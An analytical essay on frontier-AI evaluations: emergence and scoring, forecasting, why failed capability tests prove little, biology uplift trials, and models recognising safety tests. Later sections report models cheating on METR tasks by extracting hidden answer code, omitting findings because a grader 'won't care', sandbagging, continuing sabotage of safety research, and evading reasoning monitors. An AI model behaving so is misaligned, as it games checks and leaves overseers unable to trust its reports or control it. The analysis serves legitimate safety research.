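Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of the reported jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. A language model produces its answer in small pieces called tokens. They suppose that the chance of getting each token right rises smoothly as models grow. If the test gives credit only when every token is right, the score will still rise sharply.

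If each of *L* steps has the same chance *p* of being correct, and the steps are independent, then:

P(whole answer correct) = *p*^*L*

For a task that needs ten correct steps, this gives:

| Chance that each step is correct | Chance that all ten are correct | Average number of wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

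When the accuracy of each step rises from 0.80 to 0.99, an increase of about a quarter, the chance of complete success rises more than eightfold. A researcher who counted wrong steps would see steady improvement, but one who counted perfect answers might report an emergent ability.

The first row shows a second way results can mislead. A model with a per-step accuracy of 0.50 gets the whole task right about once in 1,000 attempts. If the test has only 100 questions, the model will most likely score zero and appear to lack an ability it has in weak form.

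The formula is a simplification because real steps are not independent. One mistake can spoil everything after it, and a model can sometimes notice and correct a mistake. Schaeffer and colleagues admit this, so they tested the idea on two arithmetic tasks where models from the GPT-3 family showed apparent jumps. When they rescored the same answers by how many tokens were wrong, the jumps became smooth curves. When they used many more test questions, even the smaller models scored above chance under the original all-or-nothing scoring.

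They then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests from which many of the reported cases came. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under one of two scoring methods: an exact match with the correct answer, or a multiple-choice grade that gives full credit or none. The jumps disappeared for Google's LaMDA models when they replaced the multiple-choice grade with the Brier score, which takes into account how much probability the model assigns to each option. They also produced apparent emergence in image-processing networks, where they knew of no earlier reports of it, by choosing a harsh enough measure.

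Wei and colleagues had foreseen part of this criticism. They warned that exact-match scoring could hide gradual progress, and on six BIG-Bench tasks they found that the models' loss improved while their scores were still close to chance. They thought the scoring method did not fully explain the jumps, partly because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which don't require long answers. The LaMDA result weakens that reply, since multiple-choice scoring also has a threshold. But the critique does not address their other point, that the smooth improvement in loss did not enable them to predict the scale at which the ability would appear.

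### What the critique leaves standing

Anderljung and colleagues answered the critique in an appendix to their paper, arguing first that all-or-nothing measures are often the ones that matter. People judge a self-driving car by how often it crashes, and a solution to a mathematical problem has to be right. The same goes for most of the dangers the proposals were meant to prevent. A cyberattack that needs ten correct steps does little damage if it fails at the ninth, so a regulator cares about the middle column of the table above.

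Their second argument is that nobody knows beforehand which smooth measure will predict the result. In mathematics, for example, a wrong answer could count as nearly right if the number is close to the true one, or if the model made a single mistake, such as multiplying instead of dividing. The two measures could lead to different forecasts. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly objects that researchers may identify the smooth measure only after they have seen the jump.

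Even with the right measure, a forecast would have to be very precise. Suppose a developer correctly predicts that its next model will get each step right between 95% and 99% of the time. The model's chance of completing a ten-step task could then be anywhere from 60% to 90%, and its chance of completing a hundred-step task anywhere from 0.6% to 37%. It might almost never complete the longer task, or it might succeed after a few attempts.

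Later experiments also found jumps that smoother scoring did not remove. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval, at checkpoints during training. Performance began to improve once the training loss fell below a certain value, and this turning point appeared whether the researchers measured accuracy, the probability of the correct choice or the Brier score. This could be useful for early warning, because developers can forecast loss fairly well. But they can't know the turning point for a given ability until someone has trained a model past it.

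In the 2025 study *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, researchers trained small models to do addition, changing only the random seed, which sets the chance elements of a training run. The results fell into two clusters rather than around a single average, and did so under a continuous measure too. If large models behave the same way, a developer who trains only one small trial model could miss an ability by chance. Several trial runs would be safer but would cost more.

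The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not all. According to the survey, it is unsettled which of the remaining jumps reflect real changes in a model's internal mechanisms.

Developers cannot reliably predict when a model will become good enough at something dangerous, and that is reason enough to test during training, whether or not abilities appear suddenly. Schaeffer and colleagues were right about much of the evidence available in 2023 for sudden jumps, and it is no longer reasonable to cite a steep curve on an exact-match test as proof of one.

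### Forecasting up to 2026

In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the *Financial Times* that until the company trained its next model, predicting that model's abilities was "like a fun guessing game". Barnett and Thiergart, who quote him, found a year later that forecasters still had no track record that would justify relying on them. Both authors also worried that there might be too few generations of models left to build a track record before models became dangerous.

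Researchers have since tried to make forecasting more rigorous. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports on 466 training runs with small models that exhibit "grokking", in which a network suddenly masters a task well into its training. The researchers blocked some models from acquiring the ability so that they could count false alarms. The results were less encouraging than the title suggests. Alarms based on a single signal failed on runs that only looked as if the ability was about to emerge. Forecasts calibrated under one set of training conditions did not carry over to another, and a family of methods that initially looked very promising failed a test that the researchers had specified in advance. Because frontier developers change their training conditions with almost every model, the failure to carry over is the most worrying result for early warning.

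Another method uses old tests that have become too easy to distinguish between the best models. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), judges compared pairs of transcripts from such tests, and researchers used the comparisons to predict the capabilities of newer models. The predictions held for models released about half a year after the ones used for calibration, but the method underestimated the mathematical ability of the reasoning models of early 2025. Because the judges need transcripts, the method seems better suited to checkpoints and finished models than to models that have not been trained yet.

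Those models came from a change in how developers improve their systems. The forecasts of 2022 and 2023 mostly based a model's expected abilities on its size and the computation used in its first stage of training. Developers have since relied more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. They also use more computing power when the model is run, known as inference compute, so that it can write out long chains of reasoning or make many attempts.

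A model that completes the ten-step task in the table above 11% of the time has about a 68% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. To get the same chance in a single attempt, the developer would have to raise the accuracy of each step from 0.80 to about 0.96. The comparison assumes that someone can recognise a successful attempt, which is easy for a program that has to run but harder for an untested chemical recipe.

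This change makes forecasts based on the first stage of training less reliable, and checkpoint tests that stop when that stage ends will miss later gains. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns that better software around a model, or improvements in later training, could bring larger jumps in capability than aggregate scores suggest. But it also observes that companies adopt such methods deliberately when they use them internally. A developer can therefore schedule new tests for when it introduces one, which it could not do for a trick that a user discovers after release.

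Forecasts are especially attractive where direct tests are slow. Experiments that measure how much a model helps people do something harmful can take months, while companies release new versions far more often. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes estimating this help statistically from a new model's scores on ordinary public tests. Researchers would then run experiments with people only as spot checks and for models whose estimate crosses a set threshold. The proposal is meant for minor versions, where it makes most sense. A formula fitted to older models could easily fail for a model whose abilities come from a new kind of training, as the judges' predictions did for mathematics.

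So far, models seem to have surprised researchers more often by how fast they improved than by what they learned to do. Anderljung and colleagues noted that progress on standard tests had repeatedly exceeded forecasts, and that GPT-4 scored well above expectations on MMLU. The reasoning models of 2025 also did better than predicted in mathematics, which researchers had been testing for years. Help with biological weapons was already on the 2023 lists of dangerous capabilities, and tests gave a usable warning even without a precise forecast, leading several companies to add safeguards in 2025.

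This record supports frequent testing over long-range prediction, but it covers only abilities that somebody thought to test. A dangerous ability that nobody has looked for will not appear in any trend, and Anderljung and colleagues considered it nearly impossible to test a general-purpose model on everything it might be good at.

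## What a capability test can and cannot show

Even when somebody has thought to test for an ability, the 2023 scheme relies on an argument about models that fail:

1. The model failed the test.
2. So it lacks the ability.
3. So it cannot do the harm.

The argument matters most when tests find no dangerous capabilities, because a developer may then release the model with few restrictions. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart pointed out that developers' safety plans implicitly rely on this argument, and they identified its assumptions.

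When a model fails a capability test, concluding that it lacks the ability requires assuming that the testers got it to do its best. Concluding that the model is harmless requires two more assumptions. The first concerns proxies, the substitute tasks that testers use because they can't have a model carry out a real attack. Anyone able to carry out the attack must also be able to do these tasks. The second is that the testers have thought of every way the model could cause harm.

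Success on a hard proxy task is alarming, but failure is less reassuring than it would be on an easier task, because there may be an easier way to do the same damage. For example, a model might fail a test that asks it to find an unknown flaw in a program and break in through it. An attacker using that model might still get in by tricking an employee out of a password.

### Showing an ability and excluding one

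A single success is enough to show that a model can do a task. A failure shows only that it didn't do the task on that occasion. If a model fails *n* independent attempts in a row, the highest success rate *p* that is still compatible with the result, at the usual 95% level, comes from:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

A model that succeeds on 3% of attempts would still fail 100 times in a row in about one 100-attempt test out of 20.

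| Failures in a row | Highest success rate still compatible | Successes at that rate if 10,000 people each try once |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39% | about 3,900 |
| 100 | 3% | about 300 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | about 30 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | about 3 |

A rate of 3% is not reassuring when a model has millions of users and one success could be a catastrophe. The top row reflects METR's practice of running each test task six times per model, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR's overall estimates are much more precise than that row suggests because they combine results from over a hundred tasks, but six failures on one task are very weak evidence about a model's ability to do that task.

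The calculation also covers only the testers' set-up. The main example in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) is a test of whether GPT-4 Turbo could exploit buffer overflows, a common kind of software flaw. The model succeeded in 5% of cases in the original test. When a later project gave the same model better supporting software, it succeeded in 71% of cases on the first attempt and in all of them when allowed several attempts.

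Suppose the original 5% came from 100 attempts. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 2% to 11%, and the true figure for a better-equipped user would be far outside it. More attempts with the same poor set-up would narrow the interval around the wrong number.

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can establish lower bounds on what a model can do but not upper bounds, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether elicitation was good enough. They add that a model's failure on a test is not, on its own, strong evidence that it lacks the ability.

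How much a negative result shows depends on how likely the test was to find the ability. Suppose testers initially see a 20% chance that a model has some dangerous ability. If their test would detect it nine times out of ten, a negative result lowers their estimate to about 2%. If the test would detect it only three times out of ten, the estimate falls to about 15%. A negative result can therefore be strong evidence, but only to someone who knows the detection rate, and testers seldom do. The buffer overflow case suggests that they can badly overestimate it.

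### What the proponents asked of a test

Shevlane and colleagues listed eleven qualities they wanted in the new evaluations, some for individual tests and some for a developer's whole set.

| Quality | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Threat models | Cover as many plausible routes to extreme harm as possible |
| Automated and human-assisted | Run many tests automatically, but use people to judge outputs or talk to the model where necessary |
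| Behavioural and mechanistic | Eventually study how the model produces its behaviour as well as the behaviour itself |
| Fault-finding | Search deliberately for cases with worrying results |
| Robust to deception | Rule out that the model is only appearing safe in order to pass |
| Surfacing latent capabilities | Bring out hidden abilities through prompts or further training |
| Model lifecycle | Test throughout development, including before safety training |
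| Model-level and system-level | Test the model alone and with tools, other models and filters |
| Legible | Present some risks so that people without technical knowledge can understand them |
| Wide difficulty spectrum | Range from easy to very hard, so that testers can follow progress towards a danger level |
| Safe to implement | Avoid unacceptable risk during the test itself |

Most of these qualities strengthen some step in the argument that a model is safe because it failed a test. Deliberately searching for faults and trying to bring out hidden abilities make it more likely that a failure reflects a real lack of ability. Testing with tools attached makes the proxy more like the real case. Testing before safety training matters because a model trained to refuse a request may still be able to fulfil it, and a refusal looks like a failure in the results.

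Anderljung and colleagues had a rather different list, which asked for evaluations to be standardised, objective, cheap and automatic. Such evaluations would suit a regulator comparing companies. But they also described drawing out a new model's capabilities as an "art" that calls for experience and judgement. A standard test is the same for everyone, so it will tend to miss capabilities that an inventive attacker would find. They also asked for tests that strongly indicate that a model *has* dangerous capabilities. Such tests would reduce false alarms, but the scheme needs tests that are at least as good at showing that a capability is absent.

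"Model evaluation for extreme risks" lists six limitations of evaluation. Three of them directly weaken the evidence from a failed capability test. Testers may not have thought of the relevant threat, factors outside the AI system may make a modest ability dangerous, and some properties are hard to uncover, such as an unrecognised ability or good behaviour that a model fakes for the test. A fourth, emergence, mainly affects forecasts about models not yet trained.

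The other two limitations are about people. There were too few outside evaluators in 2023, and decision-makers might trust the results too much and release risky models. Excessive trust is the most serious of the six, because developers want to launch and officials want a clear answer, so both have a reason to treat a test that finds no dangerous capability as proof of safety.

### Misuse is easier to exclude than autonomous harm

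Barnett and Thiergart think some of the assumptions are easier to justify than others. To rule out misuse, testers need to be better than any likely attacker at getting dangerous help from a model, but they don't have to find everything it can do. A developer can make this possible by giving its testers advantages the public lacks, such as a version without safety training and the ability to train it further on dangerous tasks. If skilled testers with those advantages can't get dangerous help from the model, an amateur using the ordinary product probably can't either.

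Testers lose their advantage over attackers if someone steals the model or the developer publishes it, since attackers can then do whatever the testers did. The advantage is also smaller against a government with its own specialists, whose abilities outsiders can't easily assess. A negative test result is therefore only as reliable as the developer's security, and Barnett and Thiergart considered the security of frontier companies far too weak to stop a determined state.

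The comparison with an attacker no longer works for a model acting on its own. Testers would have to get close to the model's true limit, because a misaligned system might use abilities that no human knows how to bring out. Further training can help testers reveal an ability if they have examples of it to train on, but they have no examples of a type of security flaw that nobody has discovered.

As a remedy, they proposed that regulators require developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and justify them to outside experts. Development would stop if the tests showed unacceptable danger or if the justifications were inadequate. Applied strictly, this would probably have stopped frontier development in 2024, since they thought many of the assumptions could not then be well justified. The requirement to publish is easier to defend, because it would take developers little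 effort and would let readers distinguish a test by experienced attackers with full access from an afternoon of testing through a public chatbot.

Gabriel Mukobi had made a broader case a few months earlier in *Reasons to Doubt the Impact of AI Risk Evaluations* (2024). He argued that evaluations are useful only if they improve people's understanding of the risks and somebody acts on it, and he doubted both. Some risks arise outside the AI system, and tests may add little to what people learn by observing AI in real use. Even a clear result may change nothing if companies don't keep their commitments.

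For common harms, a developer that monitors real use will learn things that its testers missed, because millions of users make far more attempts than any laboratory. But monitoring is a poor substitute for testing where the first clear sign of danger could be an attack that kills thousands of people. Barnett and Thiergart, who cite Mukobi's paper, also still see several uses for evaluations. Demonstrated abilities show the minimum a developer has to guard against, and governments can use them as shared facts when deciding on rules. None of these uses requires assuming that a model is safe because a test found no dangerous ability.

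### Measurements at the top of the scale

The 2023 proponents mostly worried that models would fail tests they were able to pass. By 2026, some of the best-known tests had the opposite problem, because models passed nearly everything on them.

METR's main measure is the time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives the model an even chance of success. A horizon of two hours means the model should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. The two hours refer to the expert's working time, and models are usually much faster.

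METR can locate that point only if it has tasks that the model fails. In a January 2026 note, METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

In an evaluation published in June, METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same supporting software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The evaluation's result depended almost entirely on how METR treated the runs in which the model cheated.

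| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | far beyond what the tasks can measure |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement.

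There are reasonable objections to each treatment. Counting a cheating run as a failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have been able to do the task honestly. Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most. Counting them as successes credits the model with software engineering skill for finding the answer key, although finding a hidden answer key is itself a worrying skill in a model tested for hacking.

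METR nevertheless concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. It based this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested that the model was not far beyond its rivals. This judgement was sensible given the evidence, but a trend is least useful for spotting models that depart from it, and those are the most important ones for a safety test to catch.

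The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that took people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for the models. Moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. A regulator who set a danger level in hours would need to take this into account.

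METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the November results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose title also includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". In one new task, models had to design AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Such a result is informative about judgement in research, but it relies on people's opinions of the work, so it is slower to produce and harder to standardise than a test that a computer can mark.

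Results from real work can be used to check the proxies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents succeeded at 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Even METR's lowest figure for GPT-5.6 Sol implies a more than 50% chance of success on an eight-hour task. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's staff know their own systems while METR's contractors start without that familiarity, so an hour of work isn't equivalent in the two estimates. Still, it suggests that tests with tidy tasks can overstate what a model does in practice, just as tests with poor elicitation can understate it.

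### Uplift and the wet-lab trial

Anderljung and colleagues use a counterfactual standard for dangerous capabilities, which counts only the risk that a model adds to what people could do without it. OpenAI had already used this approach to assess GPT-4. Testers have to compare people who have the model with people who don't, rather than test the model alone. The difference in what the two groups can do is the model's uplift.

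How much a model appears to help an attacker depends on the comparison group. If the control group may use last year's models, each new model will seem to add little, even when the total increase is large. For example, if each of five successive models raises an attacker's chance of success by 20% over the one before, together they multiply it by about 2.5. A fixed baseline, such as the internet without AI, avoids this problem but becomes less realistic every year. This kind of comparison also suits misuse much better than autonomous harm, where there is no human attacker to compare.

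The largest public experiment of this kind in a physical laboratory is Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 had only the internet. Neither group received instructions for the procedures, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

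The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus). Four people did so with the models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%). Model users succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They also tended to get further through the procedures.

The trial was too small to prove that the models gave no dangerous help. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The ratio of the two success rates could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely,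 with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The pooled result is a kind of upper bound, which Barnett and Thiergart said evaluations could not provide. It makes an effect much above 2.6 unlikely, but only for similar novices using mid-2025 models over eight weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as an estimate of worst-case risk. Participants had only four hours of training with the models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for a model to examine. More skilled users might have got more help. On the other hand, the laboratory was already equipped, and a real attacker would also have to obtain materials and join the steps together.

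Tests on computers gave very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Models working alone often outperformed the novices they were helping, so a developer who tested only the model would have predicted more uplift than novices got on the computer tasks, and far more than Hong and colleagues found at the laboratory bench. The trial with people is the better guide to what an unskilled attacker could do, though the model's own score may be closer for an expert who knows what to ask.

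### "Cannot rule out" and "has the capability"

There is a large area of uncertainty between showing that a model is dangerous and showing that it isn't. Anderljung and colleagues gave models in this area their own category, "No discovered severe risks, but notable uncertainty". Their example was an assistant that reads and combines scientific papers as well as a person but has no new ideas. They suggested limiting who could obtain a copy of such a model and watching closely for new techniques that made it more dangerous. If no clear evidence of severe risk appeared over a period such as 12 months, the developer might reclassify it as posing no severe risk.

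When a company says it "cannot rule out" a capability, it means that its evidence doesn't settle whether the model has it. Reporting this as a confirmed danger is a mistake, and so is treating it as a formality. Companies added safeguards against biological misuse in 2025 because of this kind of uncertainty.

The phrase also covers very different states of knowledge. A developer may use it because its model passed nearly every proxy task and only the slow laboratory experiments remain, or because it hardly tested the model at all. Classifying both cases the same way rewards developers for testing little. A developer could avoid this problem by publishing what it tested, how hard it tried, and the largest effect consistent with its results. For Hong and colleagues' trial, that would be an increase of up to about 2.6 times, which is much more useful to a regulator than "no significant difference".

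## Alignment tests and models that recognise them

When a developer cannot rule out a dangerous capability, its case for releasing the model depends partly on alignment evaluations. Shevlane and colleagues expected these to be the hardest tests to build. They wanted a process for establishing with high confidence that even a very capable model is not dangerously misaligned.

### Behaviour in settings nobody has tested

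One success can prove that a model has a capability, but no single observation can prove that it is aligned, because alignment covers everything the model will do after release, including in situations its testers never thought of. Shevlane and colleagues gave the example of a language agent that says it does not object to being shut down. Its answer is weak evidence of what it would do if it had a real chance to prevent a shutdown.

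They suggested several ways to narrow the gap:

- test behaviour in as many settings as possible, with AI systems writing some of the tests;
- concentrate on settings that are especially likely to expose misalignment, such as honeypots, where a model appears to have a chance to misbehave unnoticed;
- learn how and why behaviour carries over from one setting to another, since nobody can simulate every situation;
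- study the model's internal workings, for instance to see how it represents its goals or to detect when its answers misreport what it knows.

Under the 2023 proposals, testers would also check whether a model is more goal-directed than its developer intended, for example whether a chatbot has learned the goal of manipulating its users.

Tests now cover far more settings than they did in 2023. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes an audit in which one AI model sets up situations and probes how Opus 5 behaves in them. The audit covers about 1,600 scenarios, each run twice, and another model scores every transcript on several dozen traits. Anthropic deliberately started 163 of the scenarios from real working sessions that offered particularly good opportunities to undermine the company or its safety research.

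Opus 5 got the best alignment results of any Anthropic model up to then, though Anthropic cautions that the scores reflect its choice of scenarios and are useful mainly for comparing models. A model that scores half as high as its predecessor for misaligned behaviour behaves better in those scenarios, but nobody can convert its score into a probability that it would take a real opportunity to do harm. The 2023 scheme requires something close to that probability.

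Barnett and Thiergart argue that a honeypot can catch a misaligned model but cannot confirm that a model is aligned, because a model that behaves well may have recognised the trap. In their view, adding more scenarios will not remove this limit. They add that researchers lack even a theoretical approach to measuring the propensities behind a model's behaviour.

### How much a pass should reassure a developer

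A situationally aware model could recognise an evaluation and deliberately behave well during it. Shevlane and colleagues called this "deceptive alignment" and gave it as a reason not to rely on behavioural tests alone. Such a model might also do badly on a capability test on purpose, such as a test of hacking, which researchers call sandbagging. The developer might then protect the model too lightly.

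A simple calculation shows how much damage this does. Suppose that there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned, and that 99% of aligned models pass a certain alignment test. If *m* is the share of misaligned models that also pass, then:

P(misaligned, given a pass) = 0.10 × *m* / (0.10 × *m* + 0.90 × 0.99)

| Share of misaligned models that pass | Chance of misalignment after a pass | Chance of misalignment after a failure |
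|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.3% | 89% |
| 95% | 9.6% | 36% |
| 99% | 10% | 10% |

If 30% of misaligned models pass the test, a pass reduces the probability of misalignment to about a third of what it was. If 95% pass, the developer learns almost nothing from a pass. The test is still worth running in that case, because a failure would be alarming.

More tests help only if a misaligned model that passes one could still fail another. Two independent tests that each let through 30% of misaligned models would bring the probability that a model passing both is misaligned down to about 1%. But a model that passes the first because it recognises tests will probably recognise the second too, in which case the second pass adds very little evidence that the model is aligned.

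Nobody knows the value of *m* for a frontier model. Researchers can estimate it by training misaligned models on purpose and counting how many pass, but those models may be easier to catch than one that became misaligned by accident. It is more practical to ask how well models can tell tests from real use.

### Measuring evaluation awareness

Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, a 2025 paper, notes that Claude 3 Opus spontaneously reasoned about being tested during an information-retrieval task in 2024. Claude Sonnet 3.7 could later recognise alignment tests and often identify their precise purpose. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. Constantin (2026)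 named Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among them in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*.

The simplest way to measure whether a model can recognise tests is to show it transcripts and ask which ones come from tests. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) does this with 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use. About 76% of the test transcripts are chats, against 56% of the real ones, and the rest are sessions in which an AI agent writes code. A model that called every chat a test and every coding session real would therefore be right 62% of the time without recognising any signs of testing. The benchmark separates the two types, so researchers can compare test chats with real chats.

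A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier trained on models' internal states separated test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC above 0.7 in each of six models. Given one prompt of each type, the classifier would therefore rank them correctly more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal states contain information about whether a prompt is a test, but the result doesn't show that the models act on it.

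The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, examined a pre-release version of Opus 5, and Anthropic published AISI's findings. Opus 5 mentioned without being asked that it might be in a test in 9.8% of runs. AISI attributed this low rate mainly to its new methods for making tests realistic. When AISI asked Opus 5 to tell real deployment data from a synthetic copy, it was right 95% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.7.

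In a related test, AISI placed Opus 5 in the middle of a session where an AI was already compromising safety research. Opus 5 actively continued the sabotage in 2 of 1,482 samples (about 0.1%), compared with 13.6% of samples for Mythos 5. With this many samples, the true rate in those scenarios is probably below 0.5%. But AISI said it could not be confident that the result represented behaviour after deployment, because the model might have recognised the test and changed its behaviour.

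Anthropic has looked for such hidden recognition with a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions. In one case, an early version of Opus 5 was auditing expenses with instructions that did not mention grading. The model noticed that two rules counted the same receipt twice. It wrote in its reasoning that it would report both charges and point out the overlap, but the tool's descriptions included "the grader likely won't care", and the final report left the overlap out. Anthropic was mostly searching transcripts that its monitors had already flagged as concerning, so the example does not show how common this is.

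The pseudonymous blogger cheema (2026) collected Anthropic's later figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, which gives the share of audit transcripts where internal evidence linked awareness of a test to something the model chose to do.

| Model | Share of audit transcripts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

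The figure for Opus 5 is more than three times the rate at which it mentioned testing in AISI's evaluation. The two numbers come from different scenarios, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is a good reason not to assume that a model is unaware of a test because it doesn't mention it. How often models mention testing has also varied between releases. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more than earlier models did, while Opus 5 mentioned it less than the models it was compared with, for reasons Anthropic could not explain.

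### How awareness changes behaviour

Recognising a test matters for safety only if the model then behaves differently. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that models took fewer covert actions when they were more aware of being evaluated. The researchers were studying a training method meant to reduce such actions, and could not rule out that some of its apparent success came from models recognising the tests.

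Anthropic intervened directly in a Claude model's internal activity to suppress its awareness of being tested. Misaligned behaviour then increased moderately, according to a system card quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. The rate rose above the normal rates of Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 but stayed below that of Sonnet 4.5. The intervention may not have removed all of the awareness, so the full effect could be larger.

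A small experiment from November 2026 supports the same conclusion. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a test that tempted models to cheat and added one sentence telling them the test was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

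OpenAI found the opposite when Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings with how they behaved in similar situations taken from anonymised logs of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, even though in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, and only 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones, they stated in their reasoning that they were being evaluated.

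The models seem to have misunderstood the test. When a model correctly guessed that it should respect warnings, it succeeded in 61.3% of runs. When it guessed that it should resist malicious instructions planted in the material, and so presumably ignored the warnings as a trick, it succeeded in 22.8%. The test and real cases were only approximately matched, and the models that guessed right may have differed in other ways.

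These results are compatible if models adjust their behaviour to whatever a test appears to reward. Awareness of being tested would then make some models look safer than they are and others look worse, and a developer could not correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from every score. So cheema is right to ask Anthropic to publish the direction and size of the effect as well as how often awareness occurs.

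More realistic tests are the obvious remedy, but OpenAI warns that an environment that seemed real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, Infobae reports. Models can recognise even simulations built from real conversations as tests if the simulated replies from software tools are inconsistent.

### Astra and the monitoring of written reasoning

Developers use other AI models to check a frontier model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. This monitoring could catch a model that behaves well only because it detects signs of a test, if its written reasoning mentions them.

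In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to avoid detection, it could underperform on evaluations without being noticed and sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. The model card called the decrease in monitorability "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

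OpenAI also reported that Astra was better aligned than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. If the flags depended partly on the model's written reasoning, a model that reveals less in that reasoning would receive fewer flags even if it behaved no better. This probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, because Astra was also less likely to take harmful actions such as unauthorised transactions, which testers can observe without reading its reasoning.

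OpenAI based its warning largely on tests in which it had told Astra to evade monitoring, and it had seen no evidence that the model hid reasoning inside innocent-looking text. It still concluded that developers need ways to audit alignment beyond reading what a model writes.

Several experts were more worried that other companies would take Astra's design further, until humans could not follow a model's reasoning at all, according to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026). Astra uses "looped Transformers", which pass data through the same layers of the network repeatedly, so that more of the work can happen without appearing as text. One of the experts, Daniel Kokotajlo, had co-written the Shevlane paper while at OpenAI. He urged the company's chief scientist to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping reasoning readable.

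### Agents that testing cannot show to be safe

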